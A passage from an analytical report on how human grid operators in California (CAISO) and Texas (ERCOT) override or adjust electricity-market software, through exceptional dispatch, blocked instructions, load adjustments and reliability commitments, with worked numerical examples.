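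The market software also now makes some commitments that operators used to make manually. CAISO's *Section 9 Market Software Metrics* describes a minimum online capacity constraint, which makes the day-ahead market commit the amount of capacity that a particular operating procedure requires. The ISO expected the constraint to replace some exceptional dispatch commitments. If the software starts plant C to meet the constraint, the plant runs as before, but its start no longer appears in the manual record. Exceptional dispatch can therefore decline because engineers have automated the response to a need, even if the need hasn't shrunk.

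Different kinds of intervention can rise and fall independently. CAISO's *Market Performance Planning Forum* (2026) reported that operators changed the demand figure less than 1% of the time in January and February 2026, during a pilot programme to limit such changes. Exceptional dispatch averaged over 200 MW in the same two months. Planned outages explain most of January's volume, so these figures don't show that operators used exceptional dispatch as a substitute for changing the demand figure.

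### Adjusted line limits and plants without contracts

Operators can achieve much the same result as an exceptional dispatch by changing a line's limit in the software. In the congested version of the three-plant market, the line from plant A to the city can carry 250 MW. If an operator lowers the limit to 240 MW, the software moves 10 MW of production from A to B, but this change does not appear in the record of manual dispatch.

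CAISO publishes these adjustments separately. Its staff make them when the market's calculated flows differ from the measured ones, when the day-ahead and real-time programs treat a line differently, when the meters on a line are unreliable, or to keep a safety margin. For each limit, CAISO reports the range of the adjustments and how often they applied. It calculates the frequency over the whole month, even if the market enforced the limit for only part of it. If a limit was enforced for ten days of a 30-day month and adjusted throughout those days, its frequency would be about 33%.

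CAISO's monthly *Non-Resource Adequacy Capacity Report* (2026) gives some evidence of how operators apply the tariff's preference for plants that utilities have paid in advance under resource adequacy contracts. For April, it lists six exceptional dispatches of capacity without such a contract. The ISO says it chooses the most economic plants that can meet the need, and uses capacity without a contract when the contracted plants are unavailable or would not solve the problem.

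The report on contracts counts six instructions, a small number for a month in which manual instructions produced 85,761 MWh. The two figures don't give a rate, because the report counts instructions and the monthly volume is in megawatt-hours. The count also cannot show whether a contracted plant could have done the job in any of the six cases.

### Blocking the software's instructions

Operators may block a single commitment instruction from the software, such as an order for a plant to shut down, or the entire result of a five-minute run. If they block the entire result, neither the dispatch instructions nor the prices from that run go out.

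CAISO's market monitor gives three reasons for blocking instructions. The first is bad data, such as a faulty meter reading. The second is that the software does not include some plants' physical limits. For example, it does not fully model how pumped-storage plants operate. The third is a fault in one of the computer systems that the real-time market needs to run on time.

In all three cases, the operator is catching an error rather than overriding a sound result in favor of another. The monitor doesn't report how many blocks fall under each reason. It breaks down the commitment instructions only by type: start-ups, shut-downs and transitions, which move a plant from one configuration to another.

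Operators in the California ISO area blocked 12% more commitment instructions in 2025 than in 2024. Shut-downs fell from about 76% of the blocked instructions to about 63%, and start-ups and transitions accounted for all of the growth. For every 100 instructions that operators blocked in 2024, the number of start-ups and transitions rose from about 24 to about 41 in 2025, while the number of shut-downs fell from about 76 to about 71.

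Like blocked shut-downs, operators' other manual orders mostly keep plants on. CAISO says that exceptional dispatches rarely turn plants off, and that they more often increase output than reduce it. One likely explanation is that keeping C on for an unnecessary hour wastes some fuel, but if C shuts down and the grid then needs it, it may be unavailable for hours.

In each quarter of 2024 and 2025, operators blocked an average of at most 30 commitment instructions a day in the ISO's area. The monitor does not report how many the software issued in total, so the share that operators blocked is unknown.

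In each quarter from 2023 to 2025, operators blocked the whole dispatch result for at most 90 five-minute intervals. That is no more than about one a day on average, or about 0.4% of the roughly 26,000 intervals in a quarter. The monitor reports that the number of blocked intervals rose by about a third in 2025. Since the year's total was at most 360, the increase was at most about 90 intervals, or seven and a half hours.

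The ISO began blocking results in 2011, after its staff and market participants raised concerns that it was issuing prices people knew were wrong. Plants that followed the accompanying instructions would often have made conditions on the grid worse, because the software could not detect the problem. Blocking a bad interval also often means the ISO doesn't have to correct its prices later. Some of this checking is now automatic. For example, the software can block its own result if demand appears to drop by half from one interval to the next.

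CAISO also measures the size of the dispatches that operators block. It takes the difference between a plant's previous instruction and the blocked one, and divides it by 12 because five minutes is a twelfth of an hour. If a faulty meter leads the software to cut plant A from 300 MW to 150 MW and an operator blocks the instruction, that adds 150 ÷ 12, or 12.5 MWh, to the day's total. If the fault lasts for an hour and the operator blocks all twelve instructions, the total is 150 MWh. The total shows how far the software would have moved the plants, but not whether the operator was right to block the instructions.

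The monitor found a mistake in how it had counted blocked commitment instructions and warns that the figures in its earlier publications may be too high. The latest annual report uses the corrected method for both 2024 and 2025, so those two years can be compared with each other. Comparing them with figures from older reports could make it look as if blocked instructions had fallen when they had not.

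### Manual dispatch in the other western areas

The California ISO's real-time market also covers much of the rest of the western United States, as the Western Energy Imbalance Market. In 2025 it included 22 areas outside the ISO's own. Most of them are balancing areas, parts of the grid where one organisation has to keep supply and demand equal. The ISO's software dispatches plants across the whole market, but only the organisation responsible for an area can issue manual dispatches there. It does so for reasons similar to those of the ISO's own operators, such as reliability and transmission limits.

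The authority to dispatch manually is somewhat different in practice, because members such as PacifiCorp and NV Energy are utilities that often give these instructions to their own power plants. The payment rules also differ. A plant under manual dispatch receives the market price for its energy, so it cannot profit by submitting a high offer and waiting for an operator to need it.

CAISO's monitor groups the other areas into four regions. The table shows how manual energy and blocked commitment instructions changed between 2024 and 2025. Manual energy includes increases and reductions in output, except in the ISO's own area, where it is exceptional dispatch energy.

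| Region | Manual energy | Blocked commitment instructions | Most common type blocked in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO area | +15% | +12% | Shut-downs (63%) |
| Rest of California | +24% | +13% | Shut-downs (44%) |
| Desert Southwest | +3% | −17% | Transitions (51%) |
| Intermountain West | −10% | +40% | Shut-downs (54%) |
| Pacific Northwest | −7% | +75% | Transitions (83%) |

Manual energy fell and blocked instructions rose in the Intermountain West and the Pacific Northwest, while the reverse happened in the Desert Southwest, so a region's record on one kind of intervention does not reliably indicate its record on another.

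These percentages represent small amounts of power. In each of the four outside regions, manual dispatch averaged no more than 50 MW upwards and 50 MW downwards in any quarter of 2024 or 2025. The monitor does not report these amounts as a share of each region's demand, so readers cannot tell from them whether the outside regions rely on manual dispatch less than California does.

The regional totals can also hide large changes. In the Pacific Northwest, manual orders to increase output fell by 78% in 2025 among plants that take part in the market, while orders to reduce output rose by 95%. The region's total manual energy fell by 7% over the year, but in the last quarter it was 51% higher than a year earlier, as the monitor had reported in March.

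## Operators' changes to the demand figures the software uses

Operators can use a load adjustment, a change to the demand figure, to make the software bring on more supply without instructing any plant. The California ISO calls these adjustments "imbalance conformance", and PJM calls similar ones "load bias".

### From an added megawatt to a running plant

California's real-time market runs in stages. The hour-ahead run schedules hourly imports and exports, the 15-minute run can start plants that need little notice, and the 5-minute run sets each plant's output. Operators can enter a different demand adjustment for each stage.

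Suppose plant C can start quickly and produce up to 250 MW. An operator brings it on by adding 150 MW to the 500 MW forecast in the 15-minute run only. In the 5-minute run, A then produces 300 MW, C produces its minimum of 100 MW, and B produces the other 100 MW.

Customers receive the same 500 MW as before, but the grid has more spare capacity for unexpected events. Without C, B could have raised its output by 100 MW, and A could not have raised its output. With C running, B can add 200 MW and C can add 150 MW. C's start does not appear in the records of exceptional dispatch.

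Adding to the demand forecast in the 5-minute run affects output more immediately than adding to it in an earlier run. If the operator adds 50 MW, generators produce 50 MW more, and the grid will have too much power unless the forecast was 50 MW too low. Operators therefore have to keep these additions close to the imbalance they can see. They have more freedom in the earlier runs because the 5-minute run can reduce output again if demand turns out to be lower.

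### Evening and morning additions in 2025

In 2025, operators in the California ISO (CAISO) area added an average of about 1,400 MW to the demand figures in the 15-minute market and about 430 MW in the 5-minute market between 18:00 and 19:00, according to CAISO's market monitor. The 15-minute run therefore had to schedule about 970 MW more than the 5-minute run, which helped push 15-minute prices above 5-minute prices in the evening.

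Operators add the most to the demand figures when net load (demand minus wind and solar output) climbs steeply in the morning and evening. The monitor reports that hour-ahead and 15-minute additions at these times began to increase sharply in 2017, but it does not say by how much.

The highest hourly average for evening additions fell by about a fifth in 2025, from about 1,800 MW in 2023 and 2024. For morning additions, it rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to about 770 MW in 2025. The monitor gives no reason for the increase. Additions in the 5-minute market barely changed over the three years, so nearly all the variation was in the runs where operators have the most freedom.

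The largest additions were responses to particular events. Most additions of 2,500 MW or more between 09:00 and 15:00 came on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low and plants deviated from their expected output. Most of the extreme evening additions came during a short, record-breaking heat wave in late May.

The monitor calls the ISO's 15-minute additions an outlier among the western areas in both size and frequency. In its chart of the Californian areas, the ISO's scale runs twice as high as the one for its neighbours. Every area except the ISO and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower in the Northwest, adjusts demand more in the 5-minute market than in the 15-minute market.

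### Load adjustments and exceptional dispatch compared

Exceptional dispatch supplied 0.41% of the electricity used in the ISO's area in 2025. Comparing that share with the load adjustments requires converting it to megawatts. The monitor puts total wholesale costs at $8.45 billion, or about $42 per megawatt-hour, which implies about 201 million megawatt-hours. Over the year's 8,760 hours, the average load was therefore about 23,000 MW.

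0.0041 × 23,000 MW ≈ 94 MW

1,400 MW ÷ 94 MW ≈ 15

The average evening addition was therefore about fifteen times as large as average exceptional dispatch. This ratio overstates the difference because the load adjustment figure is for the peak hour, while the exceptional dispatch figure is an average over all hours.

Daily totals give a fairer comparison. Exceptional dispatch averaged 94 MW, or about 2,260 MWh a day. Operators' load adjustments added an average of 1,400 MW in the evening peak hour and 770 MW in the highest morning hour. Those two hours alone total 2,170 MWh, nearly as much as a whole day of exceptional dispatch.

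The two figures still measure different things, because exceptional dispatch energy is energy that plants produced, whereas a load adjustment changes an input to the software. If the forecast is 200 MW too low and an operator adds 200 MW, the software gets the right demand figure. A count of overrides should arguably exclude that correction, but the published averages don't separate corrections from adjustments that add extra margin.

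### The ISO's reasons and the objections to them

The California ISO's official explanation for these changes, which FERC (2020) summarised in an order on the ISO's tariff, is that the automated forecast sometimes does not match conditions on the grid. The forecast may be wrong, wind and solar plants may produce much more or less than expected, a plant may break down, or the weather may change.

Some of these problems have nothing to do with demand. If a solar plant produces 200 MW less than expected, other plants must produce 200 MW more. Adding 200 MW to the demand figure has the same effect. CAISO's *Draft Final Proposal Imbalance Conformance Enhancements* defends this shortcut by saying that operators have no feasible way to tell the market quickly about each separate cause, though it concedes that the practice is "not an exact science". A single addition can therefore cover several causes,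 such as cloud cover, a broken plant and a poor forecast.

Slides for CAISO's *Imbalance Conformance Enhancements (ICE) Issue Paper/Straw Proposal* list reasons for adjusting load, such as outages, weather and generator tests, but state that operators are not limited to them. According to the slides, the tariff already let the ISO create whatever forecast it deemed appropriate for reliability. The ISO did not propose to describe load adjustments explicitly in its tariff until December 2018, after the large increase had begun.

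In that filing, *Tariff Amendment Imbalance Conformance Enhancement* (2018), CAISO argued that load adjustment was common to all organisations that balance supply and demand. Its January 2026 slides for the *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) still called it "a ubiquitous practice". The monitor agrees that all system operators let their staff change market inputs. CAISO's argument doesn't answer its criticism, which is about how much and how often CAISO's operators do so.

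Much of the evening addition is probably a safety margin. The monitor mentions that operators also raise the demand figure to create spare capacity that can increase output quickly. That purpose fits the figures better than forecast error does, since operators add a lot in the runs that schedule imports and start plants, and much less in the run that sets final output. Forecast error also seems unlikely to explain most of the addition because forecasters could raise a forecast that was 1,400 MW too low on a typical evening.

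Powerex, which sells power from British Columbia's hydroelectric system, raised a similar concern about the 2018 filing. According to CAISO's *Motion for Leave to File Answer and Answer to Comments and Protests* (2019), Powerex pointed to frequent additions in the morning and evening and worried that a software feature called the limiter was hiding deeper problems in the market's design or operation. The limiter reduces an addition that would make the market look short of supply. If the three plants can supply 850 MW, real demand is 800 MW and an operator adds 100 MW, the software calculates a shortage of 50 MW that does not exist. The limiter then reduces the addition to 50 MW.

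Opponents said that the limiter suppressed prices and prevented shortage pricing, which raises prices when reserves run low. FERC approved the tariff changes anyway, effective 27 February 2019 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts CAISO Tariff Revisions Addressing Load Conformance Practices*, 2019). Powerex had a commercial interest in higher prices, but the pattern it described was still there in 2025.

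### The day-ahead uncertainty addition

Operators can also increase the demand figure a day ahead, in residual unit commitment, the step that secures enough capacity to meet the ISO's own forecast. Net load in the 15-minute market often differs from that forecast. In 2025, it ranged from 7,600 MW below the forecast to 6,500 MW above it.

Before May 2026, a statistical model estimated how large the upward error might be, and operators chose which percentile of that estimate to add to the forecast. An addition at the 75th percentile, for example, should cover the error about three times in four. The procedure called for the 50th percentile when uncertainty was moderate. Operators could move to the 75th or 97.5th when they expected high demand, an unreliable forecast or extreme conditions, and could use the 25th or add nothing on calm days. They could also limit the addition to the morning and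 evening peaks.

| Percentile | Hours covered | Days in 2025 | Average addition | Intervals in which it was large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 190 (52%) | – | – |
| 50th | Morning and evening peaks | 48 (13%) | 1,538 MW | 81% |
| 50th | About 16 hours | 71 (19%) | 1,052 MW | 79% |
| 75th | About 16 hours | 41 (11%) | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 97.5th | About 16 hours | 15 (4%) | 2,732 MW | 98% |

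Operators used the 50th percentile on 33% of days in total. The addition at that setting should have been enough about half the time, but it was enough in about 80% of intervals. The monitor found two causes. The model predicted the largest error in each hour, while the test covered every 15-minute interval. The test also counted the addition as sufficient whenever net load came in below the forecast. The median error in 2025 was about −150 MW, but when the monitor recreated the model for all hours, the 50th percentile was about 700 MW, which made it a fairly cautious setting.

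On the days when operators were most worried, they relied on the model's estimate at the 97.5th percentile, which was its weakest. The model used 180 past observations for each hour, so only four or five fell in the top 2.5%. In the monitor's simulation, only 1% of the model's coefficients at that percentile were statistically significant.

The monitor had no data on which percentile operators chose each day, so it inferred the choice from the size of the addition. The shares in the table are therefore estimates of what operators chose, and they don't show the reasons for those choices.

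Operators' judgement affected the requirements more directly under an earlier method. *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty* (Motley, 2023) describes how the ISO added together separate margins for demand, renewable output and the change in solar output at sunrise and sunset. Operators then added more for risks outside the forecasts, such as fires. The requirements were too high, presumably because the separate worst cases rarely happened together. The ISO changed its estimates in December 2023, and the capacity procured through residual unit commitment fell by 47% in 2024 (CAISO, *Market Performance and Planning Forum*, 2025).

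Operators' day-ahead additions averaged 656 MW over all hours in 2024 and 370 MW in 2025. The 2025 figure is about four times average exceptional dispatch. Both averages cover the whole year, so peak hours don't distort the comparison, although the additions are a capacity requirement and exceptional dispatch is energy.

The ISO's procurement of capacity through residual unit commitment rose by 15% in 2025, to an average of 440 MW, even though operators added less. The main reason was that an automatic adjustment grew from 427 to 840 MW. This adjustment replaces virtual supply, which is power that traders sell in the day-ahead market without a plant to produce it.

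Residual unit commitment also issued few binding start orders. The plants it selected had a combined minimum output averaging about 280 MW, but only 14 MW (5%) came from slow-starting plants that needed such an order a day ahead. The real-time market decided later whether to start the rest. In 2025, day-ahead additions therefore mostly kept capacity available and seldom forced a plant to run.

Since May 2026, a market product called imbalance reserves has been meant to cover the same uncertainty, but operators can still make an addition for concerns the market may not cover. They made additions of up to 810 MW for 19 hours on 11 and 12 June, according to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026).

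### What would have happened without the additions

In the three-plant example, the record would show that the operator added 150 MW to the demand figure and that plant C ran. Plants A and B could have met demand of 500 MW without C, but they would have been 20 MW short at 620 MW. The operator had to decide before knowing what demand would be, so an unused margin doesn't prove that the decision was a mistake.

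To measure the effect of the additions operators actually made, an analyst would have to rerun the market without them. The analyst would also have to estimate how importers and battery owners would have responded, and whether operators would have used exceptional dispatch instead. The monitor's review of load adjustments does not include such a rerun, so its averages show how much operators changed the demand figures but not how much extra supply resulted.

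Less public information is available about these changes than about exceptional dispatch. In October 2025, CAISO published a list of its public reports on market performance and operator actions. Anyone can look up exceptional dispatches by date and type for the previous 39 months, but day-ahead additions appear in a daily report that covers only June to September. The list's descriptions don't mention real-time load adjustments, although CAISO charts them in its quarterly presentations.

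The closest thing to a test was a pilot programme the ISO ran from late December 2025 to early March 2026 to minimise real-time additions and address their root causes. In January and February, additions in peak hours averaged about 50 MW, down from 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025, according to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). Operators adjusted demand in the hour-ahead market 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February. Power transfers between areas in the 15-minute market matched those in the 5-minute market more closely. In most 5-minute intervals, the grid had more capacity ready to change its output than a year earlier.

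The 96% reduction suggests that most of the previous winter's additions were not corrections of unavoidable errors, and that the ISO could have avoided them or replaced them with something else. But the ISO did not say what the root causes were or how it dealt with them. It also described market performance during the pilot winter as relatively quiet, despite a storm in January, and it had more battery capacity to draw on. The pilot ended before summer, so it doesn't show whether operators could do without the additions on a very hot evening.

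In comments published in August 2026 in CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market EDAM Performance*, a market participant called TEA asked for an analysis of what drives real-time load adjustments and how they affect the market. CAISO replied that it was considering the suggestion for future reports.

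## Reliability commitments in Texas

California's records mostly show what operators added to the market's result or blocked. In Texas, the software also recommends plants to start, and operators accept or refuse each one. For two runs in 2025, ERCOT has published how much capacity its operators accepted, along with the errors in the data behind the recommendations.

### The hourly run

Most power plant owners in Texas decide for themselves when to run their plants. Other American system operators schedule a much larger share of their plants through the day-ahead market, according to the *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025) by Potomac Economics, the ERCOT market's independent monitor. An owner in Texas who sells energy a day ahead can still leave the plant off and buy the energy back at the real-time price.

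ERCOT depends on owners to submit operating plans showing, for each coming hour, whether they intend to run a plant and how much it can produce. For a battery, the owner also reports how much energy it will hold at the start of each hour.

ERCOT runs the commitment software over three horizons. A study that looks eight days ahead starts at 02:00 each day and sends no instructions. The day-ahead run starts at 14:30. The hourly run covers the rest of the current day and, once the day-ahead run has finished, the next day. The vast majority of commitments come from the hourly run.

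Each hourly run compares forecast demand with the owners' plans and searches for the cheapest extra plants that would remove any shortage or overloaded line. *Discussion on Recent Trends in Reliability Unit Commitment (RUC)*, an ERCOT staff presentation (Skiles and Long, 2026), lists the software's penalty for an energy shortage as $5 million per megawatt-hour. The penalty for overloading a line was at least $100,000 in the version ERCOT used until December 2025. In the three-plant example, the first 100 megawatt-hours from plant C cost $9,000, so the software would start C to avoid a shortage of two kilowatt-hours. The software assumes that the forecast and the plans are correct, so operators have to allow for possible errors in them.

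Operators also check the inputs. They can delay a run if faulty meter readings would distort it. If the demand forecasts look unreasonable, operators pick the most plausible one and call the forecasting group.

ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1192* (2025) took effect five weeks before the October case described below. It requires operators to postpone any recommended start that can safely wait for a later run. Exceptions include plants returning from an outage and shortages severe enough to disrupt the software's performance. An operator who keeps a plant on the list for such a reason must log it.

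Operators consult the support engineer or the transmission desk before adding a plant themselves to relieve congestion. ERCOT had last-resort contracts with 16 generating units, which it could use to cover a general shortage only if no other plant was available and an energy emergency threatened.

The rule is for operators to wait whenever waiting is safe, so a low acceptance rate in one run is weak evidence of how much they trust the software. An operator who follows the rule strictly will remove most fast-starting plants from an early run, even if they are convinced that the grid will need those plants that evening.

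### From hundreds of hours to thousands

Potomac Economics counts commitments in resource-hours, one for each hour that a plant is under an ERCOT commitment. If operators commit a plant for eight hours, the count rises by eight, whether the plant produces 100 MW or 250 MW.

Reliability commitments totaled between 202 and 613 resource-hours a year from 2017 to 2020, according to *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, a presentation by the market monitor's director (McDonald, 2026). Since 2021 the yearly total has been in the thousands, though it was just under 2,000 in 2024. The average start-up time of the committed plants rose from about three hours to almost seven.

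The monitor attributes the resource-hours from 2020 to 2024 either to congestion, meaning that a line or group of lines could not carry enough power, or to capacity, meaning that the whole system looked short of supply.

| Year | Congestion | Capacity | Total | Capacity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 224 | 0 | 224 | 0% |
| 2021 | 810 | 3,242 | 4,052 | 80% |
| 2022 | 1,079 | 7,166 | 8,245 | 87% |
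| 2023 | 295 | 2,439 | 2,734 | 89% |
| 2024 | 738 | 1,237 | 1,975 | 63% |

Even the 2022 total equals slightly less than one plant running continuously all year, in a market with more than 1,250 generating resources. But the commitments were spread unevenly, so they mattered more on difficult days than this average suggests.

The series probably overstates the growth in the number of decisions. Plants that take longer to start usually have to stay on longer, so each decision to start one adds more resource-hours.

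Some of the committed plants might also have run without an order, perhaps later in the day. For 30% of commitments in 2021, owners opted out of the payment rules that come with a commitment and ran their plants at their own risk. These owners gave up a guarantee that their costs would be covered, so they presumably expected to make money.

Commitments can also lead to more commitments. Potomac Economics found that one large supplier was still starting fewer plants on its own initiative in 2024 than it once had, probably because ERCOT's use of commitments gave it a reason to wait for an order. When an owner waits, its plan shows the plant as off, the forecast shortage grows, and the software is more likely to recommend committing the plant.

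Prices also affect the number of commitments. Commitments fell in the second half of 2023, at least partly because higher prices encouraged more owners to start their plants. They rose slightly in 2024, when new solar farms lowered prices and fewer owners of gas and coal plants chose to run them. The monitor adds that forecasts of solar output may sometimes have been too high, which would have left operators worried about supply later in the day. Year-to-year changes therefore don't directly measure operators' caution.

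### Conservative operations

The jump between 2020 and 2021 is probably too large for prices alone to explain. In February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT cut power to millions of customers to keep the grid from collapsing. That June it adopted a more cautious approach, known as conservative operations, and its operators began committing more plants and doing so earlier in the day.

McDonald describes conservative operations as a policy of keeping a high level of reserves on the grid at all times. Reserves are plants, batteries and flexible customers that can respond quickly if a large plant fails or demand exceeds the forecast. ERCOT can add reserves by committing plants outside the market or by buying more in the market.

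How operators used their authority changed more than what the rules allowed. In October 2020, four months before the storm, ERCOT's procedure already required operators to judge whether each recommended commitment was valid. They could have committed thousands of resource-hours that year too, but the monitor's figures for 2020 show no commitments for capacity.

ERCOT's reserve purchases also rose. According to McDonald, market participants responded to the growing number of commitments by pressing ERCOT to buy more reserves in the market instead. Several choices in ERCOT's formula for the amount to buy raise the target. ERCOT can aim to avoid a "Watch", a public warning that reserves may run short, rather than only blackouts. It can also count batteries at less than their full capacity, or ignore spare capacity at plants that have not sold reserves.

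The amount of reserve ERCOT buys also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. In early 2023, it based its purchases of one slower type of reserve on errors in forecasts made ten hours ahead. It then switched to forecasts made six hours ahead, which are normally more accurate, and this helped reduce its total reserve purchases by about 2% in 2024.

The drop in reliability commitments after 2022 is weak evidence that ERCOT became less cautious. If ERCOT buys another 500 MW of reserves a day ahead, operators may no longer need to commit an extra plant. The number of commitments would then fall even though the grid has as much spare capacity as before.

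### 21 October 2025

The 07:00 run on 21 October 2025 showed a shortfall of about 8,000 MW for the hour ending at 19:00. ERCOT calculates the margin as the most that running plants could produce, minus forecast demand and the capacity those plants hold for reserves. If running plants can produce 600 MW and hold 50 MW of that for reserves, and forecast demand is 620 MW, the margin is −70 MW.

Skiles and Long compared this run with one from 26 June and calculated how far each input differed from its actual value. A negative error means the input was too low.

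| | 26 June, 13:00 run | 21 October, 07:00 run |
|---|---|---|
| Hour studied | Ending 21:00 | Ending 19:00 |
| Margin | −2,131 MW | −7,943 MW |
| Error in battery plans | −2,124 MW | −4,011 MW |
| Error in plans for other controllable plants | +879 MW | −3,985 MW |
| Error in wind and solar forecast | −2,124 MW | +1,017 MW |
| Error in demand forecast | −969 MW | −1,346 MW |
| Capacity operators accepted | 435 MW | 87 MW |

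On 21 October, owners' plans understated the available supply by 7,996 MW, almost exactly the size of the shortfall. Batteries accounted for about half of the understatement. The plans showed about 12,800 MW of battery capacity online for the hour, and the software set aside 4,300 MW of it for reserves. It excluded another 6,300 MW because the plans did not show enough energy for sale, which left 2,200 MW to help meet demand.

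In *Discussion on Recent Trends in Reliability Unit Commitment (RUC)*, Skiles (2025) explained to market participants that many battery owners report the same charge for every hour of the day, whether full, half full or empty. The software compares the charge at the start of each hour with the charge at the start of the next. If a plan gives 100 megawatt-hours at both 18:00 and 19:00, the software assumes that the battery will sell nothing in between, though it may sell its whole charge during the evening peak.

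ERCOT had introduced this check to fix the opposite problem. The software had overstated what batteries could supply because it assumed that they, like other plants, could keep producing hour after hour. After the change, the result depended heavily on plans that many owners filled in with a constant.

The software recommended every plant it could, about 3,500 MW in total, in response to an apparent shortage of 8,000 MW. Operators accepted 87 MW, or 2.5% of the recommended capacity. Skiles cites this as evidence that the software only makes recommendations and that operators rely on their experience to choose among them.

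Subtracting 2.5% from 100% does not give the rejection rate for the day. The hour began eleven hours after the run, and ten more hourly runs were due in between. Operators could have removed a plant at 07:00 and accepted it at 14:00. Neither presentation gives the total that operators accepted over the whole day.

In October 2025, most of the commitments that operators accepted were for slow-starting plants. Operators choose these first because a plant that needs ten hours to start may not be able to start in time if they wait for the next run. Operators can wait to commit fast-starting plants, whose owners often start them without an order when supply is tight.

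The monitor's data support this approach. In 2024, when reserves were at or below 6,500 MW, the grid averaged about 1,300 MW more online capacity than the last relevant plans had shown. Over 90% of the net error came from plants that could start within an hour. Operators can still commit those plants manually after the last regular run, so they lose little by waiting to see what the owners do.

At 17:00 on 13 September, the software calculated a shortfall of 8,530 MW for the hour ending at 20:00 the next day. By noon on 14 September, the forecast shortfall for that hour had shrunk to 4,654 MW. The understatement in owners' plans had fallen from about 5,900 MW to about 1,900 MW, enough to explain the whole improvement. Operators committed capacity in both runs, and the earlier commitment lasted 23 hours.

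This does not prove that accepting only 87 MW on 21 October was the right decision. The missing supply arrived, but operators could not be sure at 07:00 that it would. The run had also overestimated wind and solar output and underestimated demand, so operators had less room to refuse recommendations than the errors in owners' plans alone would suggest.

### 26 June 2025

In the June run, operators accepted five times as much capacity to meet a shortfall about a quarter as large. They had less time to wait, because the hour that worried them began seven hours after the run instead of eleven. The plans for controllable plants other than batteries were 879 MW too high this time, rather than too low, so an operator who assumed that even more of these plants would start would have been further off.

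Skiles lists one unit for the 13:00 run, which operators committed for four hours. At 16:00 the previous afternoon, they had already committed another unit at the same power station for the whole of the next day, and they added a third at 15:00. The forecast shortfall for the hour ending at 21:00 was 3,667 MW in the 16:00 run, 2,131 MW in the 13:00 run and 3,334 MW in the 15:00 run. Unlike the September shortfall, this one grew by about 1,200 MW in two hours as the evening approached.

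ERCOT's staff selected the June and October runs to illustrate an argument about forecast errors, which limits the comparison between them. They don't say how much capacity the software recommended in June, so nobody can compare the acceptance rates. The June figures also give the same 2,124 MW error for batteries and for wind and solar, which may be a copying mistake. The earlier presentation put the battery error at about 2,000 MW for the following hour, so the wind and solar figure is more doubtful.

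### Rerunning the software with better battery data

A change to ERCOT's market software in December 2025 reduced the number of commitments, but battery plans were still distorting recommendations in May 2026. Skiles (2026) examined three runs in *Impact of Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC)*, and each showed the worst shortage in the hour ending at 21:00. The last two columns give the energy that owners planned for their batteries to release between 19:00 and 22:00 and the energy the batteries actually released.

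| Run | Peak energy shortage | Recommended | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May, 15:00 | 2,400 MW | 2,700 MW | 6,200 MWh | 16,600 MWh |
| 12 May, 11:00 | 6,700 MW | 8,400 MW | 7,800 MWh | 18,500 MWh |
| 28 May, 06:00 | 5,200 MW | 4,600 MW | 7,100 MWh | 17,700 MWh |

On 28 May, the software recommended every available plant that was off and still could not close the gap.

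ERCOT reran each study with the batteries' measured charge instead of their planned charge. The software then recommended no plants for 9 May and far fewer for the other two days. Market participants had suspected a different setting, which determines how much stored energy the software holds back for batteries that provide reserves. When ERCOT set it to zero, the recommendations hardly changed in total, although their timing shifted on 12 May.

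These reruns are stronger evidence than the October case because ERCOT changed one input at a time. They explain why the recommendations were so large, but they can't show whether operators responded to them well. No operator could have known at 06:00 how much charge each battery would have at 21:00. The measured charge also partly reflects any plants that operators committed, since extra supply affects how much batteries sell. ERCOT has not said how much of the recommended capacity its operators accepted on those days.

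ERCOT said it would review the inaccurate plans with the companies that submit them and might change its tools or rules if the plans did not improve. Until then, operators have to discount many of the shortages the software calculates. A false shortage of 5,000 MW can look much like a real one on the screen, and operators who have dismissed many false shortages may be slower to act on a real one.

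### One logged reason, two causes

From January to October 2025, ERCOT's hourly process produced 821 commitments and manual overrides. Operators labelled 657 of them, or 80%, as congestion. Most of these concerned two limits on the power that can flow north out of South Texas.

Some of these labels puzzled market participants, who asked why operators had committed plants that seemed to have little effect on the line named in the log, and why some of those lines had not been congested in real time.

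Skiles answered the first question by explaining that a newly started plant has to be considered together with the output it replaces. If plants in South Texas are overloading the lines to the north, the software reduces their output and starts a plant on the other side. That plant may barely change the flow on those lines by itself, but it helps because it puts less power on them than the southern plants did.

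On the second question, he pointed out that the software works from plans and forecasts that may be wrong. A successful commitment could also produce the same result, because a line that would have been overloaded without the extra plant may have had spare capacity once the plant was running.

The larger problem with the labels is that one commitment can have two causes. Skiles found that 79% of the commitments labelled as congestion covered at least one hour in which the software also calculated a shortage for the whole system. That is about 519 of the 657, leaving only about 138 with no forecast shortage. The 519 make up 63% of all 821 commitments and overrides.

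In the three-plant example, A can produce 300 MW, but the line to the city can carry only 250 MW. B can produce 300 MW in the city. If demand is 580 MW, the two plants have enough capacity, but the line can't deliver 50 MW of it, so the city is 30 MW short. The operator starts C and logs the name of the line. This is purely a congestion problem, and a bigger line would solve it.

If demand rises to 620 MW, A and B are 20 MW short even if the line has no limit. The actual limit holds back another 50 MW, which raises the shortage to 70 MW. The operator might start C and again log the line as the reason. A reader of the log could conclude that a bigger line would make the commitment unnecessary, but C would still have to run to cover the remaining 20 MW.

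On 15 June, ERCOT operators committed eleven units over six runs, and every commitment covered an hour of forecast shortage. On 24 May, they committed seven units over five runs, and only one of the nine commitments covered such an hour. The logged reason on both days was the same South Texas limit.

The 79% figure also has weaknesses. It includes a 23-hour commitment even if the forecast shortage lasts only one hour, and even if the operator made the commitment because of the transmission line. The forecast shortages also came from the same owners' plans that understated supply by 8,000 MW on 21 October. Some commitments labeled as congestion may therefore have coincided with a capacity shortage that the software calculated but that did not exist.

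Logged reasons are useful for showing what an operator considered the best short description at the time, but they are a poor basis for dividing commitments by cause. McDonald told market participants that ERCOT had used commitments extensively in 2025 for congestion rather than system-wide scarcity. The logged reasons are consistent with this, but Skiles concluded that capacity needs drove many of the same commitments at least in part. If the monitor's shares for earlier years also come from single labels, the fall in the capacity share from 89% in 2023 to 63% in 2024 is uncertain for the same reason.

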